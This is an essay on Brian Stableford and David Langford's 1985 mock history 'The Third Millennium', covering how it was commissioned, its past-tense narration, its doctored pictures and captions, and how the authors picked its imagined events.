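# The Third Millennium by Brian Stableford and David Langford: premise, method and structure

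## A history of the future written from the year 3000

*The Third Millennium: A History of the World AD 2000-3000* (1985) is an illustrated book by the British science fiction writers Brian Stableford and David Langford. It is a future history, an account of imagined future events told in order and in the past tense, as a historian would tell them. Its narrators, historians living around the year 3000, look back on a millennium that begins with nuclear strikes, plagues and flooded cities, and ends with several engineered human species living very long lives at peace with one another.

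Stableford (1948–2024) had a degree in biology and a doctorate in sociology, and he taught sociology from 1977 to 1988, according to the entry *Stableford, Brian M* in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*. He taught at Reading University. He had sold his first story at sixteen and published novels steadily from 1969, many of them built around invented ecologies. In 1981, once he had tenure, he stopped writing fiction to concentrate on his academic career, as he told Cheryl Morgan in a 2001 interview for the online magazine *Strange Horizons*. *The Third Millennium* belongs to the commercial non-fiction he kept writing on the side, which included what he called "mock-reference coffee-table books". He returned to fiction in 1986.

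Langford (born 1953) trained as a physicist and often writes humor. His list *Books by David Langford* includes *War in 2080* (1979), a popular account of future military technology, and *The Leaky Establishment* (1984), a satirical novel about British nuclear research. He and Chris Morgan had also written *Facts and Fallacies* (1981), a collection of mistakes and misguided predictions, so he was well informed about how books of predictions go wrong before he worked on *The Third Millennium*. He and Stableford had already worked with the critic Peter Nicholls on *The Science in Science Fiction* (1982).

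### The commission

The idea for the book came from a book packager, a firm that conceives an illustrated book, hires the writers, adds pictures and design, and sells the result to publishers. London had many such firms in the early 1980s. By Stableford's account, they drew up glossy proposals, pitched them at the Frankfurt Book Fair, and commissioned a text only if the idea sold. Langford described the trade from a writer's perspective in *A Load of Crystal Balls*, his guest-of-honour talk at the 1985 Novacon, a British science fiction convention. He said a packager does everything one might expect of a publisher except put its name on the jacket. Royalties passed through the bookseller, distributor, publisher and packager before reaching a writer, and the packager took a share. Langford recalled statements for *The Science in Science Fiction* on which the packager had taken more than £100,000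 and owed the authors nothing. The talk is a comic performance and its figures deserve some caution, but it agrees with what Stableford told Morgan sixteen years later about how the book began.

In 1983 several book packagers decided at about the same time that 1984, George Orwell's year, would be good for selling futurology (writing about what the future may hold). One of them, David Reynolds of the firm Shuckburgh Reynolds, proposed to Stableford an illustrated history of the next hundred years, written from a future perspective. Stableford suggested that the next thousand might be more interesting. Most of what is odd about the book follows from combining Reynolds's future perspective with Stableford's thousand-year span.

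Langford joined later, after a potential publisher complained that Stableford lacked the education to cover the future of the physical sciences and Reynolds needed someone who had it. Langford's *Ansible* page on *The Third Millennium* also says the book began as a Stableford project with a biological and sociological emphasis, to which Langford added chapters on physics and technology. At Novacon, Langford said that Stableford took sociology, biology, politics, economics and philosophy, while he took "the difficult subjects like physics and SF conventions".

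The division of work between them was loose in practice. Langford claimed credit for the book's last nuclear exchange, and Stableford wrote the sinking of Japan. Reynolds kept asking Langford to add light relief to Stableford's chapters, so a joke in a passage about economics may well be Langford's. Langford said that Stableford turned out 5,000-word chapters the way other people write postcards, and had reached the ethical problems of the 30th century while Langford was still stuck around 2080.

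The Third Millennium missed the Orwell year of 1984, and Langford admitted to delivering late. Sidgwick & Jackson published it in London in 1985 at £12.95. The Australian library catalogue CAVAL describes a landscape-format hardback of 224 pages, 22 centimetres high and 27 wide, with an index and some colour pictures. Knopf published the American edition at $20 in late summer or autumn of the same year, but the month is uncertain. The bibliographic site Author Wars reports August dates from two booksellers and a printed code on the jacket flap that points to October, while Kirkus gave the date as 9 September. Open Library also lists a 1985 Methuen edition. The hardbacks had a small hologram on the jacket. The Paladin paperback, published in 1988 at £4.50, was much closer to a plain text, with 319 numbered pages and only four pages of photographs, all black and white, according to Author Wars.

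### Conjecture in the past tense

In a passage on windowless houses, Stableford and Langford write, "Internal bioluminescence was generally preferred to sunlight." The *Los Angeles Times* quoted the sentence in a 1985 review headed *The Third Millenium* [sic]. A forecaster writing that year might have argued that, if biotechnology advanced far enough, people could one day light their homes with living organisms and have less use for windows. Stableford and Langford's sentence has no "if", no estimate of likelihood and no mention of what else might have happened. The word "generally" implies that somebody has surveyed the houses of the period and found exceptions.

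*The Third Millennium* presents speculation as recorded history at every scale. Its first nuclear strike since Nagasaki "will happen (or it happened, as this volume has it)" in 2011, as the Kirkus Reviews critic playfully put it in 1985, when Israel sets off a small device above the Libyan city of Sabha. A forecaster could have written only that there was a serious risk of nuclear use in the Middle East early in the next century, but a historian is expected to say when and where a war took place and who fought it. Stableford and Langford therefore had to supply those details, although they insisted that they were offering speculation and not prediction.

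Stableford and Langford also had to name the many inventors, presidents and other people in a thousand years of history. Langford confessed that they took their East Asian surnames from the owners of Reading's Chinese restaurants. In the book, the American science fiction writer Tom Disch becomes a President of the United States in the 21st century. Gully Foyle, the hero of Alfred Bester's novel *Tiger! Tiger!*, appears as an exploiter of asteroids, and a machine for fermenting alcohol in free fall is named after Langford's friend Martin Hoare. Reynolds suspected that any name other than Smith, Jones or Brown concealed a libel. Readers outside science fiction circles see only the kind of names found in any history, which help to make the record look complete.

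Because the voice is retrospective, the reader also knows from the first page that somebody survives to write the book. However many weapons go off in the 21st century, the narrators are alive in 3000 and comfortable enough to write a general history. (The caption to the last picture identifies them as Stableford and Langford themselves, about to set off for the star Epsilon Eridani.) Langford joked that what saved the world each time was "a contract specifying nine more centuries of global history". That is a fair description of the form, in which disasters can be as large as the writers like but are always episodes, and the reader's question is how people got out of them.

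### Four periods, unevenly filled

Constance L. Foster, who reviewed the book for *Library Journal*, named its periods as crisis, recovery, transformation and the creation of a new world. She gave no dates for them, so events near the boundary between two periods can only be placed approximately. The events that Langford and the reviewers dated still fall in an order that fits her four names well.

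The crisis begins with the strike on Sabha in 2011. More nuclear weapons go off at intervals through the century, and the last exchange comes when Brazil attacks Argentina at New Year 2079. There are three engineered plagues. The polar ice melts and leaves London half under water, and volcanic upheaval destroys Japan. An anonymous reader who owns a copy writes on the website encyclopedia.lol that societies get through these years by a long period of energy austerity, which ends only when fusion power arrives.

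Recovery seems to start in the 22nd century, when the arms race winds down. The Kirkus reviewer attributed this to "cool heads and a cold economy". Fusion supplies a worldwide grid with electricity too cheap to meter. The United Nations grows powerful, at first through rents from those who farm the high seas, and moves its headquarters to Amundsen City in Antarctica. Biological engineering becomes routine, and nobody wins the 2124 Olympics, because athletes engineered for their sports have made competing pointless. But the enforced spread of single-crop farming also eliminates a billion peasants, according to the *Los Angeles Times* reviewer, who says the book treats this as a technical choice.

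In the period of transformation, the engineers start to modify the human body. By 2485 there are merpeople, with gills, flippers and an extra layer of fat under the skin. Other new races include the "fabers", whose bodies are suited to life without gravity. In the 26th century, engineers bring back *Tyrannosaurus rex* as a vegetarian. Langford admitted that there was no economic case for the animal, but he and Stableford thought it would be fun, and that people who had the technology would think so too.

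The new world that follows has an interstellar drive, a race of "starpeople", and a late meeting with aliens who look much like them, on the principle that form follows function. People in the 28th century still read, even though information can be transferred directly to their brains. When local newspapers asked what the book said about the town of Reading, Langford gave them this passage instead. As the narrators write, an ice age is setting in and humanity has split into several species that live together peacefully.

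The earlier of these periods get more space. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer counted about 160 of the 224 pages for the first 400 years and found the remaining 600 years "considerably more vague". That is about 40 pages a century up to 2400 and fewer than 11 a century afterwards. The later figure must be lower still, because the remaining 64 pages include the index.

The Third Millennium gives more room to its early centuries than to its later ones. This is natural for writers in 1985, who had something to reason from when they wrote about 2050 and very little when they wrote about 2850. It is odd for historians in 3000, because their own century would have left them the most documents and living witnesses, and a general history normally becomes more detailed as it nears its author's day. The thinning follows the limits of 1985 so closely that it is hard to read it as the narrators' choice,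 although they might have given the crisis and the recovery more room because they thought those events had made their world. The book's proportions, at least, are those of a forecast.

### Tamlyn, Jory and the starlings

The passage on "Solid Artificial Photosynthesis", or SAP, a technology in which engineered organisms make protein, illustrates the book's method. According to Langford, Stableford wrote this part. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer retold the story in some detail to complain about it.

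*The Third Millennium* describes the research first. Tamlyn works on the problem in Florida and Jory in California, and neither appears again. Somebody in Texas takes it up next, then Australians in Queensland, then Indians and Chinese, and finally Brazilians. The book then describes the consequences. From about 2282 until some time in the 2290s, people fail to notice that the new systems suffer more from the weather than ordinary plants do, and that starlings are peculiarly attracted to them. By the time people realize this, new species of starling have evolved that are especially good at pecking holes in the systems.

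The reviewer called the list of researchers "maddening irrelevant detail", liable to put readers to sleep just before the only good part. The reviewer also noticed a connection that the narrators don't make. Peasants would have seen storm damage or greedy birds within minutes, but by the 2280s single-crop farming had left no peasants. The reviewer thought this irony "remains invisible to the authors", and blamed the book's indifference to society on Stableford and Langford's scientific training. The review mentions only that Stableford had studied biology, but he had also spent fifteen years inventing ecologies and taught sociology for a living, so a deadpan joke seems more likely than an oversight. The joke did not quite work, though, since a careful and hostile reader missed it.

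Citing this passage and others like it, the review argued that the book lacks a tellable story with a beginning, a middle and an end, and offers "an unending procession of details connected only by chronology". It contrasted the book with Will Durant's *The Story of Civilization*, which it considered vast but readable. It said Stableford and Langford had produced "an outline; the story remains to be told".

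Part of the reviewer's complaint would apply to any history book. A survey of the whole world over ten centuries has to cover food, energy, war, religion and sport, and it will name people who never reappear. The list of SAP researchers even serves a normal historical purpose, since it shows a technique spreading from American laboratories to the countries with the most mouths to feed. But a reader who comes across James Watt in a paragraph on steam engines has usually heard of him and can supply half the connections. No reader has heard of Tamlyn, so an invented history has to spell out every link between events, and The Third Millennium is short of explanation. Reynolds cut some 25,000 words from the typescript and, by Stableford's account, took out whatever resembled an explanation, so the reviewer may have been describing the effect of the cuts.

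Kirkus's reviewer, by contrast, enjoyed the book, calling it "plausible, detailed" and an "imaginative romp" in which "every imaginable human activity receives its due". But the reviewer singles out separate attractions: the abandoned Olympics, the merpeople, and an advertisement for the adventures of a 24th-century heroine named Deathwish Hehir. Nothing in the review contradicts the charge that the parts fail to join up. The reader at encyclopedia.lol found the book compelling when he skimmed a library copy as a child in the early 1990s. Some thirty years later he bought a copy, read it properly, and decided that it did not hold up.

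### Two earlier histories, and where to shelve this one

H. G. Wells had already used this form in *The Shape of Things to Come* (1933), which purports to be a history textbook from the early 22nd century that a diplomat read in dreams and wrote down. Its table of contents could pass for that of a real textbook, with chapters called "Europe in 1960" and "The Last War Cyclone 1940-1950". Wells did more than Stableford and Langford to explain how the document reached his readers, and even included a chapter called "Gap in the Text", as though part of the manuscript were missing. The next chapter is called "Melodramatic Interlude", perhaps because he too felt that chronology alone would not hold readers. He also began with events his readers remembered, such as the changes in warfare after the First World War, before moving on to invented ones.

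The other precedent was *The 2024 Report: A Concise History of the Future 1974-2024*, which Sidgwick & Jackson published in September 1984. It appeared under the name of the economic journalist Norman Macrae, though the reviewer for the *London Review of Books* described it as conceived by a scientist, an economist and a "computerman". It also began with the known past, covering a full decade of it. In the reviewer's summary of what follows, the two superpowers jointly put the rest of the world to rights in the "gunboat years" of 1993 to 2005. The 165 nation states then slowly wither away, as people work from anywhere by telecommunications and an international agency called Centrobank issues poor countries the money to grow as fast as they can without inflation. The reviewer thought the book was written mainly to entertain, but it is plainly also an argument against what Macrae called "neurotic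 over-government".

Wells describes the creation of a world state and Macrae the elimination of governments, so each gives the reader one process to follow throughout. Stableford and Langford also had one in mind, the effect of much longer lives on how people behave, but they covered twenty times as many years as Macrae in a book only 26 pages longer, and much of their explanation was lost before printing. Their history also opens fifteen years after its publication date, so it is invented from the start and has no familiar events to lead the reader in.

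Cataloguers have never agreed on how to classify the book. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* describes it as nonfiction, Author Wars lists the British, American and paperback editions as non-fiction, and Open Library files it under "Forecasts". The library catalogue of Universiti Teknologi Malaysia summarises it as two scientists' forecast of the history of the next millennium, based on present knowledge, which is exactly the description the authors had tried to prevent. Foster, however, thought it led readers towards "a new concept of science fiction", and Fantastic Fiction, which reprints her review, lists the book as a novel. The reader at encyclopedia.lol first found it in a library, on what he thought was the wrong shelf.

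Langford himself calls *The Third Millennium* "futurological non-fiction" and lists it with the non-fiction in his bibliography. He could have used another of the bibliography's categories, "non-fact", which he applies to two earlier books that pass off an invented document as a real one. One is a reconstruction of the *Necronomicon*, the imaginary book of spells in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and the other is a supposed Victorian report of a meeting with beings from another world. *The Third Millennium* is also an invented document, but the date range on its title page made it clear to buyers in 1985 that the book was about the future.

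## The pictures and captions as documents from the future

The first edition of *The Third Millennium* looks like a popular history. It is more than half a metre wide when open, and its pages hold maps, tables and many pictures. Stableford told Morgan that Reynolds had wanted an illustrated "history book" from the start, so the pictures were part of the plan before the writing began.

The hardback jackets carried a foil hologram. Langford said that the packager had wanted a space scene in the style of the film *2001*, but it went wrong for reasons the authors never learned, and the packager substituted a ready-made hologram of a nautilus shell. Stableford and Langford asked what a shell had to do with the book, and read on the jacket proof that it symbolized world unity. The publisher's representatives then showed advance copies to booksellers, who had seen the same shell on a Jonathan Cape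 book the week before. The British edition had a hologram of two acorns instead.

Other people's copies support parts of the story, although it sounds too neat. Foster mentioned the holographic nautilus in her *Library Journal* review, so the American edition evidently kept the shell. A contributor to the collectors' website 45worlds owns the Canadian edition, published by Methuen, and reports two acorns on its scratched hologram, which the collector explains as a reference to something in the book. Langford knew of no such reference, and suggested that the packager was hinting that a pair of nuts had written it. His own page about the book lists the cover artist as "Standard commercial hologram". He may have forgotten an acorn somewhere in the text, but more likely the collector assumed, as readers ordinarily do, that a picture on a book relates to its contents, and the pictures inside depend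 on readers making the same assumption.

### Photographs of things that had not happened

A photograph of a bombed street in a history book brightens the page, but it is also evidence that the street existed and looked like that. An invented history has no such evidence, so somebody has to make it. In 1985 that meant using scissors, paste and an airbrush, or putting a new caption on an existing photograph.

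Kirkus's reviewer described an "eerie image" of London half under water. The narrators could have stated in a sentence that the sea had flooded London, but the picture adds an unnamed witness, who must have been nearby to take it. Another picture, which the reviewer called a snapshot, the kind of picture families take, shows a child playing outside Amundsen City. A reader can gather from it, without help from the text, that people have brought up children in Antarctica and that the children can play outdoors.

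The merpeople appear in what the same reviewer called "mock-photographs", which 20th-century sceptics were welcome to examine. The reviewer thought they looked like Daryl Hannah, who had played a mermaid in the film *Splash* the year before. But merpeople have extra fat under their skin, which suggests a build closer to a seal's than to hers. Either the comparison was loose or whoever made the pictures had the film in mind.

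Deathwish Hehir, the 24th-century adventuress, appears in an advertisement for a "3-V" show, 3-V apparently being what comes after television. The advertisement is a cleverer kind of evidence than the photographs. A photograph of a merperson has to look as if a merperson really sat in front of a camera, and any clumsiness in the montage gives it away, whereas an advertisement only has to look designed, so a designer in 1985 could simply make one. It can be lurid and untruthful, as real advertisements are, and still show what people of the period were expected to enjoy. Historians of the 20th century use old posters in the same way.

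The Jack Spratt Grass Chop is the picture that people remembered best. Stableford had written serious pages on artificial photosynthesis and synthetic food, and the packager illustrated them with a chop made of grass. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer worked out that the chops had been cut from a photograph of an ordinary lawn and laid in a modern frying pan, with the traditional paper frills around the "bone" ends. Langford also noticed blades of grass sticking out. The brand name is a joke about the chop having no fat, which the Jack Sprat of the nursery rhyme could not eat.

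The picture of the chops is hardly meant to be a convincing view of future food, since the frying pan belongs to 1985. Yet two reviewers treated the chops as part of the book's future history. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer reported that people in 2100 "are subjected to" them, and Foster listed them among the book's future happenings, between computerized infantrymen and artificial pets. Langford's account leaves it unclear whether Stableford's text mentions the product at all. If it does not, both reviewers got the chops from the packager's joke.

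### Corrections by telephone

According to Langford, the packager chose the pictures and wrote the captions. He said that "authors aren't troubled with minor things like the pictures and captions" until the final layout is already at the printer's, in this case a cheap firm in Italy. He saw some of the pages at that stage and had to correct what he could by telephone and telex.

Nearly all that is known about these repairs comes from Langford's Novacon talk, a comedy routine. In his newsletter, *Ansible 45*, Langford (1986) cheerfully quoted the Birmingham science fiction group's verdict that it was "Too humorous". His descriptions of the pictures are the more reliable part, because anyone with a copy of the book can check them, and the *Los Angeles Times* reviewer independently described the frills on the chop. Nobody can check his account of the telephone calls, in which he probably improved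 the dialogue. He may also have had much longer than the three minutes he says he had for one caption.

One photograph was meant to show how people had stored computer data over the centuries. Its caption listed cassettes, disks and bubble memory, a type of chip that stored data as tiny magnetized spots. The object representing bubble memory looked to Langford like a large ball bearing, and the disk was a 45 rpm single. He made the packager telex a correction to Milan.

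The picture could have been left alone and the mistake blamed on the narrators. A historian in the year 3000 could easily mistake a pop record for a computer disk, much as archaeologists now argue over what some Roman objects were for. But buyers in 1985 would have thought the publisher had made the mistake, since many of them owned both records and computer disks. A picture of a merperson, even a poor one, cannot be wrong in this way because no reader has a real one to compare it with.

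The picture of a fusion accident needed a different kind of repair. In the text, a fusion reactor fails undramatically. Langford called it "a sort of .003 Mile Island", after the American nuclear power station that had an accident in 1979. This is physically sensible, because a fusion reaction dies out when its fuel cools. But the artist had airbrushed an enormous fireball. By the time Langford saw it, nobody was going to repaint the picture or rewrite the chapter, so he could change only the caption.

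A caption describing a great explosion would have contradicted the text, and one describing a minor fault would have looked absurd under the fireball. Langford therefore dictated a caption that began "Propaganda picture circulated by anti-nuclear group in 2091". This attributes the artist's exaggeration to opponents of nuclear power, who wanted people to believe the accident had been that severe.

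The new caption also added to the history. The 2090s now had an organized campaign against nuclear power that thought fusion worth attacking and was willing to fake a photograph. None of this had been necessary until the artist got the explosion wrong. The caption also makes the narrators look like good historians, since they appear to have found the picture in an archive and recognized it as propaganda. Langford called this his least convincing rewrite, but it is surely the best of the three, because the fireball is presented as the fake it is, while the picture of London has to pass for a real photograph of a flood.

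Langford tried something similar with one of the book's engineered plagues. The original caption described the struggle to contain a deadly virus, but the picture showed surgeons with their arms deep inside a patient, as if, he said, they were hunting for the virus with tweezers. He needed a disease that surgeons could treat, so his replacement caption said that the virus caused huge disfiguring warts, which crack surgeons had to stop from spreading. The packager asked whether he was joking, and then changed "warts" to "cancer".

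Viruses can cause both symptoms, so the caption remained medically plausible after the change. But the plague had gained the first symptom because of a badly chosen photograph, and the packager replaced it with a more serious one because the first seemed silly. Langford and the packager each wrote part of the caption that went to Italy, and nothing printed beside the picture would tell a reader who wrote which part.

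### The authors at home

The last picture in the book shows two men in silhouette against a sky full of stars, planets and galaxies. The caption begins grandly, with the authors gazing into the universe and contemplating "the end of progress". It then says that they are actually in "Langford's recreation area", looking at a projection of the sky as it appears from Epsilon Eridani, and that they will set off for that star soon after their history is published.

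This caption works much like the propaganda caption. The picture looks like one thing, and the caption explains that it is an artificial image of another. The explanation also partly excuses the astronomy, because a projection in a recreation area doesn't have to be accurate. Epsilon Eridani is only about ten light years away, so the night sky there would look much like Earth's, without galaxies crowding overhead.

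Langford, however, attributed both the picture and the caption to the packager, who had slipped them in as revenge for the authors' jokes. If he was right, the packager turned Stableford and Langford into residents of the year 3000, though the idea fits the book so well that a reader would naturally credit the two writers with it. Langford's own suggested caption broke the fiction by presenting them as writers in 1985 worrying about sales: "The universe, or the remainder shelf? Which shall it be, Stableford?" This parodies the end of *Things to Come* (1936), the film of Wells's future history, in which two men stand before a field of stars and one asks the other to choose between the universe and nothing.

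### "Disregard the pictures"

The first reviewers liked the artwork. Kirkus's reviewer wrote that the "bountiful illustrations" boggled the eyes and found the 3-V advertisement delightful. Foster praised the "creative photography" and thought it gave a new meaning to déjà vu. Even the *Los Angeles Times* reviewer, who found the book monumentally tedious to read, conceded that the trick photographs had a certain understated, if sometimes undergraduate, humor.

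The reader at encyclopedia.lol first picked up the book as a child because of its nautilus hologram. When he returned to it as an adult, he found that nearly all the pictures inside were stock photographs, which passed for future objects and events with varying success. He thought that illustrations, or photographs taken for the purpose, would have made the book more convincing as a history from the future.

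He and the reviewers may not disagree. The pictures the reviewers singled out, such as the drowned London and the grass chop, were altered or invented for the book, and it is easy to praise those and forget the rest. An unaltered stock photograph is harder to make convincing, because everything in it dates from the 20th century and only the caption places it in the future. If the caption is also careless, as with the surgeons, the picture isn't believable. He was right to want better art direction, though a bigger budget would not have produced the propaganda caption.

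Stableford and Langford disowned the pictures and captions. Langford re-created their radio interviews in a comic profile of his co-author, *Six and a Half Things You Didn't Know About Brian Stableford*, which he revised in 1991. In it, the interviewer opens the book at random and asks about a picture of a 27th-century electronic device for sexual stimulation. "Disregard the pictures," says Stableford, explaining that other people added them without the authors' knowledge. Langford asks the interviewer to ignore the captions too, and then the tables and maps.

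Langford's scene is a comic composite, and the disclaimer goes too far, since he made up an anti-nuclear group for one caption and a disease of warts for another. But the general point agrees with what he had said at Novacon in 1985, and it matters to anyone who quotes the book. A picture is evidence of what the packager and his artists thought would look good. A caption is also the packager's unless there is reason to think otherwise, and even Langford's rewrites show only what he could think of to rescue a picture he had not chosen. It would be unfair to cite the fireball as Stableford and Langford's warning about fusion, or the surgeons as their forecast of how doctors will fight a virus. The tables and maps are harder to judge. They look like the most carefully researched part of any history book, but Langford does not say in his joke who drew them up.

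The hardback is some help, since Author Wars notes that page 224 credits all the illustrations and photography. The 1988 paperback may be more useful. Its publisher replaced the hologram with a cover painting by Chris Moore and bound the few remaining photographs together between pages 158 and 159, away from the events they were meant to document. Readers who want to know whether Stableford seriously expected people to eat Jack Spratt Grass Chops could look in its chapter on synthetic food.

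## How the authors decided what would happen

According to the American edition's jacket copy, "Brian Stableford and David Langford believe we can" predict the next thousand years. They had tried to keep that claim off the book. Langford said at Novacon that they had spent hours drilling the packager in the words "speculation – not prediction", and joked that they kept waking up screaming after reading the jacket.

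Stableford and Langford tried, without much success, to explain to interviewers that they were speculating rather than predicting. They had worked out how a nuclear strike on Libya in 2011 could happen and what might follow, without claiming that it would happen. In the comic radio interview in Langford's profile of Stableford, the interviewer listens to this explanation and then asks on what grounds they make "this very daring prediction".

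Langford openly wanted to avoid being proved wrong. In G. K. Chesterton's novel *The Napoleon of Notting Hill* (1904), people play a game called Cheat the Prophet. They listen respectfully to what clever men say about the next generation, wait until the clever men are dead, bury them nicely, and do something else. Langford thought the safest course was not to play, "or at least, pretend not to play". As a further precaution, the book's history started fifteen years after publication. He expected the strike of 2011 to be the first failed prediction he would have to explain, and said every copy would have crumbled to dust by then.

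Stableford and Langford's disclaimer fits the book's names, dates and places much better than its general outline, because they did have predictions about the kinds of trouble ahead. Stableford told Morgan they had agreed that an ecological catastrophe was "inevitable" in the near future, and that wars with atomic and biological weapons were "highly likely".

### Running one trend for too long

Langford spent part of his talk on how other people get the future wrong. He called one popular method "Spot the Trend". He joked that pundits in 1982 had graphed the home computer market and discovered that everyone in the United Kingdom, goldfish included, would own 38.61 home computers by November 1985, the month of his talk. He also mocked the American designer Buckminster Fuller for supposing that everybody would eventually be able to afford a personal space shuttle because the world economy would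 keep growing by at least 4% a year.

Langford's objection to Fuller, that inflation sometimes reaches 5%, is funny but weak, because economists normally remove inflation before they quote a growth rate. A stronger objection is that steady growth becomes implausible over many centuries. An economy that grows by 4% a year doubles in about 18 years and is 50 times its original size after a century, which is at least imaginable. It is about 330 million times its original size after five centuries, and about 10^17 times after a thousand years.

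If energy use grew at the same rate, people would need the Sun's entire output in about 800 years. They were using roughly 10 trillion watts in the mid-1980s, and the Sun emits about 38 trillion times that. Even if each unit of economic output came to need only a thousandth as much energy, that would delay the limit by just 176 years, and demand would still exceed the Sun's output before the year 3000.

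Small errors in the rate also matter far more over a thousand years than over thirty. If the true rate is 3% and a forecaster assumes 4%, the forecast is too high by a factor of about 1.4 after 33 years and nearly 16,000 after a thousand.

Langford found the same fault in Chesterton's prophets. One learns that the world is growing more merciful and concludes that people will give up meat. The next predicts that they will also give up vegetables and live on salt, and then a pamphlet called "Why should Salt suffer?" arrives from Oregon.

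### Hackett and Kahn

Langford used General Sir John Hackett's *The Third World War* as his example of wishful thinking. In Langford's summary, the Soviet Union destroys Birmingham with a nuclear weapon, NATO drops four on Minsk, and the whole Soviet state promptly collapses from within. Langford compared this to a horror story that ends with the hero waking up. Hackett had dated the attack 20 August 1985, which had already passed when Langford spoke in November.

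Langford thought the safe way to forecast was boring, and his example of it was Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization. He borrowed a joke from the critic Clive James, who had watched Kahn on the BBC in 1974 and proposed a unit of time called the "Hermie", about five to twenty-five years from now. James's law of forecasting was that all present trends would continue over one Hermie, "only more so", unless something stopped them.

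This is less than fair to Kahn. *The Year 2000* (1967), which he wrote with Anthony J. Wiener, starts from a "multifold trend" of thirteen strands, including population growth, the accumulation of scientific knowledge and an increasing capability for mass destruction. A surprise-free projection carried these strands forward without a major interruption to produce a "standard world", which Kahn and Wiener used as a baseline. They then described eight variations from it and several possible nuclear wars, and included a chapter on "Other Twenty-First Century Nightmares". They also knew about Fuller's mistake. One of their graphs, of research spending and national income, is headed "Failure of Naive Extrapolation", presumably because a research budget that always grew faster than the economy would eventually exceed national income.

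Kahn and Wiener even called their work speculation in the subtitle of *The Year 2000*, *A Framework for Speculation on the Next Thirty-Three Years*, and they gave their article in Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967) nearly the same title. The main difference from Stableford and Langford is that Kahn and Wiener set several futures side by side, so a reader could see which assumption had changed between one and the next. Stableford and Langford wrote their book as a history, which limited them to one version of events.

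Langford may have softened towards Kahn, whose death in July 1983 he had apparently not noticed. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction entry *Kahn, Herman*, which carries the initials of Nicholls and Langford, describes Kahn's books as an intriguing mixture of hits and misses, about as accurate as science fiction.

### Somebody has to reach 3000

A Radio Oxford interviewer also accused Stableford and Langford of wishful thinking. Langford's answer, which he called boring, was that anyone writing as far as the year 3000 needs some optimism about the near future, unless they want 950 years of people "eating bats and fighting general elections with pointed sticks". He said they had been realistic and had thrown out all sorts of short-term events that looked like wishful thinking. When the interviewer asked for an example, he jokingly offered a meteorite that would hit Margaret Thatcher in spring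 1986.

The boring answer is sound as far as it goes. It makes the whole history conditional, because if people are still writing general histories in 3000, no earlier war can have wiped them out. Hackett presents his convenient collapse as a result of the war he describes, whereas Stableford and Langford assumed survival before they described anything. But an assumption made for the sake of the story is not evidence that the world will survive. Stableford told Morgan that they had decided at the outset to be as optimistic as possible, and only then described the argument from genetic engineering and long life that they used to justify their optimism.

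The requirement also shaped particular events. Langford, by his own account, "grew bored" with nuclear wars and declared that the exchange of 2079 was the last. Kirkus's reviewer, working only from the finished book, credited the end of these wars to cool heads and a cold economy. Both explanations can be true, since an author who decides to end a series of wars still has to give the people in the story a reason to stop fighting.

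The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer made a different charge of wishful thinking, that the book assumed the steady triumph of rationality over politics, economics and human biology. The reviewer also objected that Stableford and Langford supplied bioengineering as "a new panacea" where traditional engineering had reached its limits, although most human interventions in nature had left it less stable or poorer. Their contract for a thousand years of history required that somebody survive, but it didn't require new organisms to solve most of the survivors' problems.

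The charge is too sweeping, because the book's artificial photosynthesis fails when starlings peck holes in it. But the reviewer was right that needing a happy outcome is a poor reason to expect a particular technology to produce one. The same reviewer thought the book's main virtue was showing how people might become "marginally wise enough" to avoid blowing themselves up.

### Safe bets

Although Langford joked about Kahn, he admitted that "we went for lots of safe options". He said genetic engineering would obviously be big business unless research stalled or the Moral Majority, an American conservative Christian movement, got it banned. This prediction follows Clive James's law, including the "unless".

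Stableford and Langford put a runaway greenhouse effect and melting icecaps near the beginning of the millennium and a new ice age at the end. Langford, who called this sitting on a thousand-year fence, thought it was the book's safest prediction because the weather was bound to get either hotter or colder.

The reader at encyclopedia.lol remembered the book as saying little about climate change and treating the energy crisis mostly as a matter of peak oil. The sources from 1985 are more reliable here. Langford described the warming within months of publication, Kirkus's reviewer described London half under water after the icecaps melted, and the *Los Angeles Times* reviewer listed a rise in sea level among the disasters. The later reader may have meant that the book gives the subject little space. He also found little about renewable energy, which fits better with Langford's report that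 the *Guardian* had objected to what it took to be a slighting reference to solar power.

The peak oil passage, as he described it, is a better piece of extrapolation than Fuller's. Oil companies pump the easiest oil first, so each barrel takes more energy to extract than the last. Eventually extraction uses nearly as much energy as the oil provides, and pumping more no longer helps. This limit follows from the reasoning itself, and it gives the people in the book a reason to live frugally until fusion arrives.

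Engineered plagues were another safe bet, and Langford said that he and Stableford had put in three "to be on the safe side". He added that one of them would have been a remarkable prediction of AIDS if the book had come out some time before they wrote it. Including three plagues improves the chance that at least one will resemble something real, but it makes the whole history less likely to come true as written, because all three have to happen. The book hedges on climate in the same way, by including both warming and cooling. This covers both possibilities only if the reader ignores the dates; otherwise, two large changes have to happen in the right order. The extra events make the book riskier as a forecast, but Stableford and Langford were not claiming to predict the future.

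### Things people would do for fun

The vegetarian *Tyrannosaurus* came out of a discussion with the packager about the sinking of Japan. Stableford had just sunk the country in the book's future history, and Langford said he did it out of pique because Langford had declared the nuclear wars over. The packager feared for Japanese sales and suggested a third world war between Finland, Albania, Puerto Rico and Liechtenstein instead. The authors replied that the best-selling Japanese science fiction was all about earthquakes sinking Japan, except for the kind with men in rubber suits. This led the packager to bring up monsters, and the authors gave him the dinosaur as a consolation.

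Langford nevertheless justified the animal on the principle that people will build some things simply because they enjoy them. He drew on the science fiction writer John Sladek's theory about why fictional robots so often look human. The human shape is not very efficient for a machine, but on this theory people want to make artificial people so badly that they will build humanoid robots as soon as they can. *The Third Millennium* accordingly has a humanoid robot who reads too much Dostoevsky and becomes suicidal. Langford claimed credit for realism because he and Stableford had not named the robot Marvin, after the depressed robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

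This rule is more serious than it sounds, because a forecaster who counts only economic motives will miss much of what people do with a new technology. The *Los Angeles Times* reviewer made nearly the same point as a complaint, using J. Robert Oppenheimer's phrase "technically sweet" for the projects scientists enjoy most. The reviewer thought a taste for such projects had distorted the authors' view of history, which may be true, though the 26th-century geneticists in the book presumably share that taste.

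The private jokes follow no such principle. Besides the borrowed characters and the friends' names, the authors had somebody blow up the asteroid Ceres to promote a novel by their colleague Bob Shaw. They also invented a German wine company called Misttafelwein, and Langford claimed to be shocked to learn that *Mist* is German for dung. The packager cut a reference to "Thatchertown (formerly Sellafield)", which would have renamed a nuclear site after the prime minister.

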